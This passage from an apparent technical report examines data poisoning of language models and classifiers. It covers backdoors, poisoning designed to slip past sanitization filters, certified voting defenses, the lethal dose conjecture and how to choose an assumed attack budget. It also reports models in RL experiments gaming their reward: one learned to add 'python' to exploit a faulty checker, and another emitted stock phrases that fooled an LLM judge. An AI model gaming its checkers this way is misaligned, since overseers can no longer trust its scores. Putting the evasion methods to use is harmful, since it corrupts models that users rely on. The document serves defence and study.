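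Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave a theory for such results in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. They proved that when every wrong label is equally likely, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as data grows, provided the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible labels. For ten digits the limit is 90 percent, and about 89 percent of the labels in the digit experiment were wrong. These networks need no special training method to cope with the noise.

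Language models are similarly tolerant of random noise in pretraining. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on web text mixed with random tokens, which imitated the gibberish from incorrectly decoded web pages. The model's loss on clean text rose by 0.2 percent when random tokens made up 5 percent of the data, and by about 1 percent when they made up 20 percent.

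In fine-tuning, the effect of errors depends on whether they are in the text or the labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports tests on three models fine-tuned to classify reviews as positive or negative. Putting typos in 40 percent of the reviews changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Flipping 20 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and flipping 40 percent lowered it by 9 to 37 points. With two labels, flipping 40 percent leaves a fifth of the original correlation between inputs and labels.

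Reinforcement learning can withstand a lot of random error too. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write code and scored each program with unit tests. Their training method compares a group of answers to the same problem, and for some groups they reversed every test result. Reversing the results for a share p of the groups reduces the average training signal to 1 − 2p of its normal strength, just as randomly flipped labels weaken a correlation.

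The model's average score stayed within 1 point of the 89 it reached with correct rewards when up to 20 percent of groups were reversed. It lost about 2 points at 30 percent and dropped sharply from 40 percent. These figures come from three to six runs per setting, and the 95 percent interval at 20 percent noise extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Errors in individual answers did more damage than whole reversed groups, lowering the model's best score by roughly 4 points at a rate of 10 percent.

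Tolerance for noise also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite a math experiment in which a Qwen model scored 72.0 percent after training with rewards reversed on 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were reversed.

Methods designed for random noise add little computation to ordinary training. A developer who can estimate how often annotators confuse each pair of labels can adjust the training loss to compensate. Another method drops the examples that still have a high loss early in training, because neural networks tend to learn clean patterns before they memorize mistakes. Both methods keep most of the data.

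### What changes when someone chooses the errors

Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 examples, and 100 of them concern a rare topic, such as a small company. If an accident corrupts 1,000 examples at random, on average 0.1 of them will concern that topic, and there is about a 90 percent chance that all 100 of the topic's examples remain intact.

An attacker with the same 1,000 examples can make all of them about the company, so that they outnumber the clean examples on that topic ten to one. The overall corruption rate is 0.1 percent in both cases, so a developer who knows only the rate can't tell a harmless accident from a successful attack.

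An attacker who can only change existing labels needs even fewer examples. Changing 51 of the topic's 100 labels gives the wrong answer a majority. Random errors would have to corrupt about half the dataset, or 500,000 examples, to do the same, so choosing where the errors fall makes each one roughly 10,000 times as effective.

Training is more complex than a majority vote, but experiments support the general point that concentrated errors do more harm than scattered ones. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned a small model for tasks such as sending a customer's message to the right department, using 2,818 examples written and labeled by a language model. Replacing 10 percent of the labels with random wrong ones had no detectable effect, and replacing 20 percent lowered accuracy by 3.4 points.

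They then replaced 20 percent of the labels again, but this time changed each one to the wrong option that models most often confused with it. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points, more than twice the earlier drop. Each result comes from one run, and the researchers chose the confusable options using the test set, which may exaggerate the difference. Still, they weren't trying to do as much damage as possible, and a real attacker could also choose which examples to corrupt.

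Accidental errors can also be concentrated. Khan and Misri had a second language model label the test examples, and it disagreed with the original labels 3.5 percent of the time. It picked the confusable option in 16 of its 33 disagreements on questions with several named options. A developer who uses a language model as an annotator should expect some of the model's mistakes to reinforce each other, even without an attacker.

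In reinforcement learning, training itself can find and exploit a checker's errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and the share of problems it solved fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. In another case, stock opening phrases could cause the language model serving as judge to misjudge answers. Eventually 94 percent of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

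Neither failure required a high error rate at the start. The errors were dangerous because the model could trigger them repeatedly, and each success made the behavior more common. A low measured error rate is therefore not enough to show that a reward checker is safe. In the arithmetic experiment, the model didn't learn to exploit an error that occurred only half the time its trigger appeared.

### Trusting clean data to dilute the poison

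Some common habits can amount to assuming there will be no attack, though few developers would say outright that they expect none. One is relying on a large volume of clean data to outweigh the bad. This works for random errors, because collecting more data from the same source makes the correct answer's lead over wrong ones easier to detect.

Enlarging the dataset works poorly when an attacker concentrates on one topic. In the example above, doubling the dataset to 2,000,000 examples would raise the number of clean examples about the company to 200, but the 1,000 poisoned ones would still outnumber them five to one. The developer would need 10,000,000 examples for the clean ones about the company to match the number of poisoned ones. Collecting 900 more clean examples about the company would have the same effect, but the developer would have to know which topic the attacker had picked.

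For a backdoor, even that may not help, as the nearly constant doses that Souly and colleagues found suggest.

### Removing only what looks unusual

Another habit, called data sanitization, is to delete examples that look strange and trust the rest. It catches many accidental errors because garbled text and mislabeled images often stand out. It also stopped many early poisoning attacks, whose designers had not considered that a defender might filter the data.

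Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks that took filtering into account. By adding 3 percent poisoned data, which got past several kinds of anomaly detector, they raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3 to 24 percent and that of a film-review classifier from 12 to 29 percent. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) attributes such failures to the assumption that poisoned examples lie far from clean ones. An attacker can place poisoned examples close together so that each looks normal beside the others, or adjust each one until the detector accepts it.

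Those were small classifiers, but recent work on language models shows the same weakness. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short, ordinary-looking answers that gave them a hidden preference for a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The attack survived 11 defenses that filtered or rewrote the data, including a control that removed a random 10 percent of it.

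Some of these defenses had advantages that no real defender would have. In one, a language model screened every example after receiving a full description of the attack and its target. In another, a language model paraphrased every answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was then asked for its favorite in questions where Reagan was a possible answer. It named him 80 percent of the time after the random-removal control, and still did so 64 percent of the time after the informed screening and 60 percent after paraphrasing. Models trained on clean data almost never named him.

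The main filters, which looked for unusual word frequencies or used a language model as a judge, caught less than 6 percent of the poisoned examples. They flagged clean data about as often, so they did little better than chance. The same filters caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset with a conspicuous trigger word, so a filter's success against a familiar attack is poor evidence that it will stop a different one.

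In most of the experiments, however, all of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, so the attack's success depended on the poisoned share rather than the count. Adding clean data should therefore help against this attack, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. The most plausible attacker is someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset, not someone who posts comments on the web.

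Draganov and colleagues also didn't test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern. Asking the trained model directly about its preferences raised suspicion in every test of the simple attack, but also in 30 percent of tests on a clean model. These questions were much less reliable when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

Filtering can work better if it targets something the attack needs. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a small amount of poison can change a model only if the poisoned examples reinforce one another, for instance by repeating a trigger or a false association. Their filter for images paired with text looks for repeated phrases and for examples whose images resemble one group of examples while their captions resemble another. It removes examples that rank as suspicious on several such measures.

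In tests on 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4 percent of the poisoned examples and 5.4 percent of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed 46.9 percent of the poison and 23 percent of the clean data. Thirteen of the 19 attacks succeeded no more than 1 percent of the time against models trained on data that TraceGuard had filtered.

Removing most of the poison doesn't always stop an attack, though. In one case, TraceGuard removed 91 percent of it, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1 to 94.0 percent. The remaining 9 percent was still enough to cause harm. A defender should therefore compare the number of poisoned examples left after filtering with the number the attack needs.

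Li and colleagues also report several ways the filter fails. In one test, an attacker who knew how it worked varied the wording of the poison, which cut the share of poison removed to 12.7 percent. The attack then succeeded 16.5 percent of the time instead of 1.6 percent. In tests of another attack, the filter missed the poison at all four poisoning rates below 5 percent. That is a serious limitation for pretraining, where a backdoor may need far less than 0.01 percent of the data. The filter also removed between 5 and 20 percent of the examples from datasets with no poison.

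Another approach limits the damage that any example could do, regardless of whether it looks corrupted. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) applies this approach to preference data, where each example records which of two answers a person preferred. The defender assumes that an attacker has reversed at most K preferences, and removes the K examples whose reversal would affect training the most, whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

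The researchers tested the method on 160,000 comparisons with 30 percent reversed, which they call a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. When the attacker had reversed the most influential comparisons, removing those comparisons reduced the model's deviation from a cleanly trained one by 88 percent. Against an attack aimed at producing a particular model, the method worked only when combined with regularization, which keeps the model close to its starting point. The combination reduced the deviation by 9 percent compared with regularization alone.

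At smaller attack budgets, discarding useful data could do more harm than the attack. The guarantee no longer holds if K is too low, but raising K too far makes the developer discard clean examples unnecessarily. The theory and most of the experiments also concern a much simpler model than a transformer. But the method avoids the main flaw of sanitization, because an attacker can't evade it by making the poison look normal.

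### Judging safety by average accuracy

Developers also tend to treat good average scores as a sign that the data was clean, but an average gives little weight to rare inputs. If a model gets every question about the small company wrong, and one in 10,000 test questions concerns that company, its accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points.

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025), Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues measured the same problem for image classifiers with backdoors triggered by a small patch on the picture. An unpoisoned model classified 93.35 percent of clean test images correctly, and so did a model trained with 0.01 percent of the images poisoned. But when the patch was present, the poisoned model gave the attacker's chosen label 97.6 percent of the time. With 1 percent poisoned, the attack always worked, and clean accuracy was 93.28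 percent.

The same paper proves that an effective attack of this type leaves a statistical difference between the clean and poisoned datasets, and it provides a test to detect that difference. But to use the test, the defender needs a reference dataset known to be clean, and someone who has collected trillions of tokens from strangers probably has no comparable one. The proof also applies only to classification and to attacks that add a trigger to existing examples.

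An average can also hide the effects of accidental noise. In another test, Ru and colleagues used garbage drawn mostly from a narrow range of tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. This raised the loss on clean text less than fully random garbage did, but average accuracy on four classification tasks fell from 71.2 to 69.8 percent when a simple linear classifier used the model's output. Accuracy showed no such drop with a slightly more complex classifier, so this is weak evidence of harm. It still suggests that a developer should test a model on the tasks it will perform and not rely on loss alone.

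### A test for each data source

A developer can decide whether to treat a source's errors as random by asking three questions about it:

1. Could anyone gain by choosing these errors?
2. Could that person choose where the errors fall?
3. Would the harm show in average metrics?

The random-noise assumption is reasonable if the answers are no, no and yes. The questions apply to everything the source could contain, including errors nobody has seen yet. A source with many honest mistakes and no known attack still does not qualify if an outsider could profit from adding errors of their choosing.

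For some sources, the answers are mixed. A language model that labels data has nothing to gain from its mistakes, but they may be concentrated in certain categories. The developer doesn't need a poisoning defense against them, but should measure accuracy in each category rather than assume the errors cancel out. For a reward checker, the developer must also ask the first two questions about the model being trained, since that model can gain reward by repeating whatever triggers an error in the checker.

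Developers can sometimes change the answers by redesigning how they collect data. In the earlier case, where an attacker has bribed 10 percent of the annotators, random assignment gives the bribed annotators only about ten of the 100 examples about the small company. If annotators picked their own items instead, the bribed ones could take all 100 and mislabel every one.

Developers can treat text as random noise when their own software garbled it while decoding web pages. Nobody outside the company gains from these errors or decides which pages they affect. The experiments with random tokens suggest that the harm is small and grows with the amount of garbled text, so developers can monitor it by measuring the loss on clean text. An ordinary quality filter is enough for these errors, but if the software fails mostly on one language or character set, developers should also check that part of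 the data separately.

This conclusion covers only gibberish caused by the developer's own decoding errors. If the gibberish was already on the page when the crawler arrived, someone could have put it there deliberately. For example, the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor attack might look like badly decoded pages to a developer.

Bad votes from a chatbot's users can't safely be treated as random noise. Most are probably careless clicks or honest disagreements, but a company could profit if the model learned to recommend its products. A user can also target the errors by asking about a particular product and voting only on those answers. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, a single user planted invented facts this way. A few false claims about one product would barely change an average score, so the developer should assume that an attacker chose the bad votes,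 even if nearly all of them are accidents.

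## Pricing a worst-case guarantee: certified defenses

A certified defense is the strongest protection when an attacker may have chosen the errors in a data source. It comes with a proof that no set of poisoned examples up to a stated size, called the certified budget, can change a given output. The proof applies to individual outputs, not just to an average over inputs, and covers every attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

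### How voting limits an attacker

Most certified defenses for poisoning rely on a vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the version that later work builds on:

1. Split the training data into separate parts, called shards. A hash function, which is a fixed formula applied to an example's content, determines where each example goes.
2. Train one model on each shard.
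3. Give each new input to all the models and return the answer with the most votes.
4. Use the vote count to calculate how many poisoned examples that answer can withstand.

Adding or deleting an example changes only one shard, so it can change only one vote. The proof pessimistically assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of that vote. The attacker does the most damage by moving it from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. An answer is therefore safe from k poisoned examples if it leads by at least 2k + 1 votes.

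Suppose 100 models vote, and 70 choose one answer, 20 choose another, and the rest scatter. The lead is 50, and each poisoned example can switch at most one vote, which cuts the lead by two. With 24 poisoned examples, the attacker could narrow the vote to 46 against 44. One more could make it 45 each, and the attacker might win the tie, so the certified budget is 24.

Replacing an example means deleting one and adding another, which can affect two shards, so the same vote certifies robustness to only 12 replacements. Exact copies of a poisoned page all go to the same shard, so a curation pipeline that repeats the page seven times doesn't give the attacker seven votes.

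The proof works only if each model depends on its own shard and no other. Levine and Feizi ensured this by sorting the examples in each shard and fixing the random seeds. Deduplicating a whole web corpus before splitting it could break this condition, because adding a poisoned page might remove a similar clean page that would have gone to another shard.

### The price of certifying 250 documents

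Certifying an output against 250 poisoned documents, the number that worked for Souly and colleagues, requires a lead of 501 votes. The developer therefore needs at least 501 models, even if they always agree. The largest models in those experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that text 501 ways leaves about 519 million tokens per shard, enough for a model of about 26 million parameters at the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That is less than half the size of the smallest model that Graf and colleagues trained.

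The main drawback here is lost ability, since a vote among models this small can't replace what a 13-billion-parameter model has learned. Computation is a smaller problem. The 501 small models have about 13 billion parameters between them, so running them all takes roughly as much computation as running the single large one. Training them takes much less, because each model sees so little text.

To keep the large models, the developer would need 260 billion tokens for each shard, or 130 trillion in total. That is about 22 times Olmo 3's training mix, and every answer would require running 501 large models. With 10 trillion tokens in total, each shard could support a model of about 1 billion parameters.

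These figures are minimums because real votes are rarely unanimous, and they cover only the simplest backdoor. Hu and colleagues used 500,000 documents to make an agent run an attacker's command, and certifying against that many would take more than a million shards.

### Accuracy and certified budgets on images

Most measurements of this trade-off come from small image datasets. Levine and Feizi tested handwritten digits (MNIST, 60,000 training images), small photos in ten categories (CIFAR-10, 50,000) and German traffic signs (GTSRB, 39,209). The certified budget in the table is the number of changes at which half the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

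| Dataset | What the attacker can change | Shards | Certified budget | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Anything | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST | Anything | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| GTSRB | Anything | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| GTSRB | Anything | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Anything | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Anything | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 50 | 25 | 90.9% |
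| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |

More shards allow a larger lead, but only if the models stay accurate enough to agree. With 250 shards, each CIFAR-10 model trained on about 200 photos and was right only 35 percent of the time. Their votes scattered, so accuracy and the certified budget fell. Digits are easier to learn, so 20 images per shard were enough for a useful vote.

The results are much better when the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share features learned from the complete set of unlabeled images, and only the labels have to be split. Going from 50 shards to 1,000 multiplied the certified budget by almost 16 and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. A developer who can rule out changes to the items themselves, for example because a contractor only labels them, gives up far less accuracy for a guarantee.

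*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tested a harder task, sorting 1.28 million reduced-size photos into 1,000 categories. A single model was right 52.5 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.9 percent with three shards and 18.3 percent with 16, and even a unanimous vote of 16 certifies a prediction against only seven poisoned images. On a much easier test that allowed 100 guesses per photo, accuracy fell only from 97.0 to 83.2 percent with 16 shards.

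Wang and Feizi saved computation by using narrower networks for smaller shards. Training all 16 networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single model, but classifying the 50,000 test photos took at least 78 seconds instead of about 14.

A developer could decide how many shards to use, without much compute, by training one model on the amount of data a single shard would contain. If that model performs poorly, voting won't help much. On the photos, a model trained on a third of the data scored 32.9 percent, and the three-way vote raised this by only 3 points.

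Later methods use similar votes to guarantee protection against larger poisoning budgets. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes how to reuse each example in several models, in a pattern that limits its total influence. Another method adds a run-off between the leading answers. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the models to measure how well the vote withstands label changes. All of these methods still require training many models.

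### How much poison any defense can tolerate

Better algorithms may not solve this problem. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit that would apply to every defense. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a particular input right, and the developer has N examples. They conjectured that no defense can guarantee the right answer once the attacker controls more than on the order of N/n examples. If a task needs 1,000 examples and the developer has 1,000,000, the limit is on the order of 1,000 poisoned examples.

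Suppose two possible versions of the truth call for different answers to the same input. Let δ be the total variation distance between the data they produce, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the two versions apart. An attacker who changes a share δ of the data, on average, can make data from one version look exactly like data from the other. So the share of poison that defeats every learner is about one divided by the number of clean examples a learner needs.

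Wang and colleagues proved the limit for three kinds of problem and left the general case as a conjecture. In one, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so the learner can only memorize them. If an input appears m times among N examples, a learner must see about N/m examples to encounter it once, so the limit is of order m. The attacker therefore needs roughly as many false examples of an input as there are true ones. For the small company with 100 examples in a dataset of 1,000,000, that means around 100 false examples, however large the rest of the dataset is.

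If the conjecture holds, voting is already close to the best possible defense. A developer can split N training examples into about N/n shards of n examples each, and a clear majority among the models trained on them certifies a budget of order N/n. A much larger guarantee would then require learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues also trained the models on randomly altered copies of their images, which roughly doubled the certified budget on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB at similar accuracy.

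Developers train large language models on nearly all the good text they can get because the models keep improving with more of it. For the hardest abilities, n is therefore close to N, and the limit could be a handful of poisoned documents. Easier outputs need less text and can tolerate more poison. This is only a rough guide, since the conjecture concerns classification and an attacker who can delete examples as well as add them.

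*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates how much an attacker can damage a model's general quality. The conjecture considers one input at a time, but an indiscriminate attacker has to damage predictions on many inputs with the same poison, and examples that spoil one prediction may not affect another. The image results overestimate the attacker in the same way, because Levine and Feizi let the attacker use the whole budget again on each test image.

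### Certifying what a language model writes

Voting is harder for text because changing one token can change everything after it. Models trained on different shards may also split their votes between equally good wordings.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) deals with the second problem by separating stability from validity. An output is stable if k poisoned examples cannot change it, and valid if they cannot turn it into a specified harmful output. The paper's method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates the fewest votes an attacker would have to take from the leading tokens to make the harmful token win.

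Suppose 50 of 100 models choose "Add" as the next word, 48 choose "Combine", and none choose the harmful word. Moving one vote could create a tie between the two leaders, so the stability budget is zero. But after 32 changes, the harmful word has at most 32 votes and the two leaders share at least 66, so one of them has at least 33. The validity budget is therefore 32.

For longer text, the models vote on each token before continuing, and the weakest vote determines the budget for the whole passage. Voting on complete phrases is faster, but the votes are more divided because each model may word the phrase differently.

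The strongest result concerns tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other software. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100 and trained a separate adapter on each shard for a 1-billion-parameter model. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data, to produce a different valid call. That is almost the maximum for 500 shards. The adapters' vote chose the correct tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model without fine-tuning.

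Training everything took under two hours on one graphics processor, but answering a request on one processor took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel could remove the delay but would require more hardware. Adapting only the last three layers made answers up to six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54 percent and the median budget to 163 examples.

The count of 249 examples is more useful than the 0.5 percent rate. It exceeds the 20 to 100 examples that planted backdoors in several fine-tuned chat models, but is below the 750 or more that Pallakonda and colleagues needed for harmful agent actions. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 adapters used the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining could influence every vote.

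Ghitu and Wicker also trained models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on preference data split into 20 shards, which allows an attack budget of at most nine changes. At that budget, they certified that the attacker couldn't force the first harmful token for 93 to 99 percent of prompts, depending on the model. This is a collective certificate, which assumes that the attacker has to attack a batch of 100 prompts with the same nine changes. For attacks on a single prompt, the share fell to 26 to 55 percent, which is the more relevant range for a defender worried about targeted poisoning.

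Stability was weaker still. With ordinary voting and a budget of nine, the average certified passage was at most half a token long. Adding a run-off increased this to about one token.

Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem, and their test prompts contained no planted triggers. The voting proof still applies to a prompt with a trigger if the developer counts the votes on that prompt. If an attack within a budget of k changed the answer, the winning answer's lead would be smaller than 2k + 1. The developer can therefore stop such attacks by refusing to act on leads that small, but this requires checking the votes on every request, not just on a test set.

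### Protection beyond the certified budget

A vote often withstands far more poison than its certificate covers, because one poisoned example rarely controls a model's output. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 percent of the preference data with an existing attack designed to insert a chosen subject, such as Tesla, into answers. In the most vulnerable models, the attack succeeded 40 to 49 percent of the time against a single model and less than 6 percent of the time against a vote of 20. It was not designed to defeat voting, so one designed to do so might do more damage.

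Wang and Feizi found similar but limited protection on photos. The backdoor's trigger was a black square. With 32 poisoned images and a large square, a vote of 16 cut the attack's success from 70 to 23 percent. With 384 poisoned images, the attack succeeded about 97 percent of the time even with the vote. When the square was a single pixel, the backdoor was harder to learn, and the vote cut success from 81 to 2 percent with 3,843 poisoned images.

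They attribute this to the number of poisoned examples in each shard. Splitting the data keeps the proportion of poisoned examples roughly the same but leaves fewer of them in each shard, and the backdoors they tested needed a minimum number to work.

This fits the finding that poisoning a language model during pretraining takes a nearly constant number of documents. Suppose a developer divides 260 billion tokens into ten shards and trains a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each. The vote can certify robustness to at most four poisoned documents. But if an attacker spreads 1,000 documents evenly over the shards, each model gets about 100, the number that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Reaching 250 in every shard would take about 2,500 documents. This estimate combines two separate sets of experiments, so it is a prediction to test, not a guarantee.

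An attacker who knows the hash function might try to aim documents at just over half of the shards, which would take only about 1,500 documents. Wang and Feizi describe a hash function with randomly chosen weights that makes this difficult if the developer keeps the weights secret. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the weights.

### Certificates without shards

Some methods certify ordinary training instead of replacing it with a vote. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range for every parameter at each training step, wide enough to include every value that any permitted poisoning could produce. After the last step, it checks whether any model within those ranges could give the wrong output. The method has worked on tasks in energy forecasting, medical imaging and autonomous driving. But the ranges can grow at every step until they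 allow almost any model, and the guarantee is then useless even if the real model is safe.

Exact calculation avoids this problem but is extremely slow. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) wrote the attack, the whole training run and the final test as one optimization problem, whose solution gives both the worst possible attack and the exact damage it does. They applied it to models with a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training examples. On a dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only for attacks that changed fewer than six labels. Methods based on ranges certified nothing useful in the same experiments, so researchers can at least use exact solutions to measure how much precision those methods lose.

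Randomized smoothing trains many models on random samples of the data, with random noise added, and returns their most common answer. If the clean and poisoned datasets look nearly the same after this randomization, the models' answers can't differ much. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) measures this similarity with f-divergences, which express how far apart two probability distributions are. A defender can assume separate limits on how many examples the attacker alters, how much each image or label changes, and how large a trigger the attacker later adds to the input.

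Rose and Oprea used small image datasets, training 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. When distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, they could certify correct answers on more than 45 percent of test images against a backdoor attack that poisoned 2 percent of the training data. An earlier smoothing method could certify almost no images once more than 0.5 percent of the data was poisoned. But a program that always answered "1" would be right about half the time, regardless of poisoning.

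The result also assumes that the attacker makes only small changes to each image. In trigger-free tests on the full set of digits, doubling the permitted change removed nearly all the benefit of assuming a limit. Such limits suit an attacker who slightly alters existing photos, but not one who writes new web pages.

### What a certificate is worth

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, warn that certificates may provide "security theater". They write mainly about attacks that alter a model's input after training. In that setting, a certificate shows how much an input would have to change before the answer could change. It does not show that nobody has already tampered with the input, or that the answer is right, since a classifier that gives every input the same answer would be certified every time.

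The same problem arises with poisoning. Suppose an attacker gets 50,000 documents into a dataset with 501 shards, or about 100 per shard, and this is enough to plant a backdoor in every model. When the trigger appears, all 501 models give the attacker's answer. The unanimous vote has a certified budget of 250, so changing another 250 documents would not alter the answer, but the attacker has already chosen it. A certificate rules out a successful attack only if the attacker's real capacity is within the budget, and the proof cannot establish that.

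Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by revealing which outputs are easiest to change, so developers should restrict access to them. They worry more that a company that advertises a guarantee may become complacent and neglect other protections. They accept that partial protection is better than none but expect people to misunderstand what the guarantee covers.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that it is still worth certifying models against small changes to inputs, measured with formulas called ℓp norms. A defense without a proof is only known to stop the attacks people have tried, and researchers have repeatedly broken such defenses with stronger attacks. A certificate prevents this by proving that the defense holds against every attack within the certificate's limits.

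The tests of anomaly filters and TraceGuard support that argument by showing that an attacker who knows how a filter works can redesign the poison to get past it. A valid voting certificate holds against any redesign that stays within the budget.

Mangal and colleagues also argue that, in theory, accuracy and certified robustness need not conflict if inputs with different labels are far enough apart. That argument does not apply to voting defenses against poisoning, because they weaken each model by training it on less data. If the lethal dose conjecture is right, no other defense can tolerate a much larger poisoning budget with the same data and learner.

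The two sides disagree more about how people will use the mathematics than about the mathematics itself. Both arguments support publishing a certified budget with an estimate of how much poison the attacker could insert. A budget of nine poisoned examples is useful against a contractor who could get at most that many past review, but almost useless against a state that publishes thousands of pages.

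### Where certificates are affordable now

Certified defenses are not yet practical for pretraining a capable general-purpose model. Even the minimum of 501 shards would weaken each model far too much, and the resulting guarantee would cover only a small attack.

Certified defenses are practical for some fine-tuning. The best candidates are tasks that a trusted pretrained model can learn from about a hundred examples and that have a limited set of outputs, such as choosing a tool or routing a message. A developer could use one ordinary model for conversation, which would have no guarantee, and hold an ensemble vote only before an action such as a bank transfer. A delay of 150 seconds might be acceptable before such an action, and checking the certificate each time would also cover prompts with triggers.

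Certified defenses also suit classification with labels from outside sources, provided the attacker cannot edit the items themselves. The CIFAR-10 results show that a certified classifier can withstand hundreds of changed labels with little loss of accuracy.

A developer can also make a worst-case guarantee easier to achieve by choosing what the attacker's budget counts. Wang and Feizi mention a variant that splits data by collection date, which protects against attacks that start late enough or are short enough. The same proof works if all the data from one contractor goes into the same shard. The budget then counts dishonest contractors, however many examples each supplies, and a lead of five votes is enough to protect against two of them.

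Splitting a web crawl by domain would work the same way against a propaganda network that owns its sites. The Pravda network has 190 domains, however, so a guarantee against it would require a lead of 381 votes. The method would do little against an attacker who posts comments on thousands of other people's sites, because those comments could reach every shard.

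## Setting the assumed budget and writing the justification

A certificate against nine poisoned examples, or a filter that removes 95 percent of the poison, is useful only if the defender has some idea how much poison will arrive. Nobody can observe that amount in advance, so the defender has to assume one. People who study decisions against opponents disagree about how to choose it.

### Three rules for choosing a budget

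Suppose a developer wants to protect a web crawl from two attackers. A commenting campaign could insert 4,000 poisoned documents into the training set, and a state publisher could insert 50,000. A backdoor from either would cost $20 million in retraining and harm to users. The developer puts the chance of an attack during this training run at 5 percent for the campaign and 0.5 percent for the state, and assumes any attack it doesn't block will succeed.

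| Defense | Price | Attackers it stops | Worst total cost | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quality filters | $0 | Neither | $20 million | $1.1 million |
| Strip comments from pages | $0.1 million | Campaign | $20.1 million | $0.2 million |
| Train only on vetted sources | $3 million | Both | $3 million | $3 million |

The minimax rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, selects the option with the smallest worst-case loss, which here is vetted sources. The rule requires a list of possible attacks and the damage each would do, but no probabilities. Supporters of the rule argue that an intelligent opponent has no stable probability of attacking, because the opponent looks for weaknesses that the defender thought were unlikely to be exploited.

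However, the answer can depend on which attackers are on the list. Suppose the developer adds to it an employee who can rewrite the whole dataset, which none of these defenses would stop. The worst cases become $20 million, $20.1 million and $23 million, and the rule now recommends the ordinary filters, because all spending on defense looks wasted against an attacker who can defeat every option.

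In adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed in 2009, the defender weighs attackers by likelihood and loss. The defender would choose comment stripping here because it has the lowest expected cost. The defender also models what each attacker wants, what an attack would cost them and how they would respond to the defense, rather than assuming that attacks occur at a fixed frequency. For example, a campaign that can no longer use comments might pay for press releases instead. If half of all campaigns would switch and succeed, the expected cost of stripping comments rises to $0.7 million, which is still the lowest of the three options.

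This rule needs the most information, and for poisoning much of it would be guesswork because so few real attacks are on record. But the developer may not need an exact probability. In this example, a backdoor would cost $20 million, so vetted sources are worth the extra $2.9 million only if the chance of a state attack exceeds 14.5 percent. If a backdoor would cost $1 billion, the threshold falls to 0.29 percent, and vetting is worthwhile at the developer's own estimate of 0.5 percent.

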